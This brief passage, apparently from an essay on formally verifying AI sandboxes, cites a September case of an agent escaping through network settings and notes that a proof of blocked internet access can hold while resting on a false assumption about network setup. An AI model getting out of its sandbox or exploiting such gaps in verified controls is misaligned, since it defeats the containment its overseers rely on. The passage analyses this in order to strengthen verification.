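The escape through the network settings in September shows that a proof's assumptions matter even for software. Engineers can already write a specification that a sandbox blocks all traffic to the internet, and proving that it does would rule out many attacks. But a proof that assumed the network was set up correctly could have been valid even while the agent was online.
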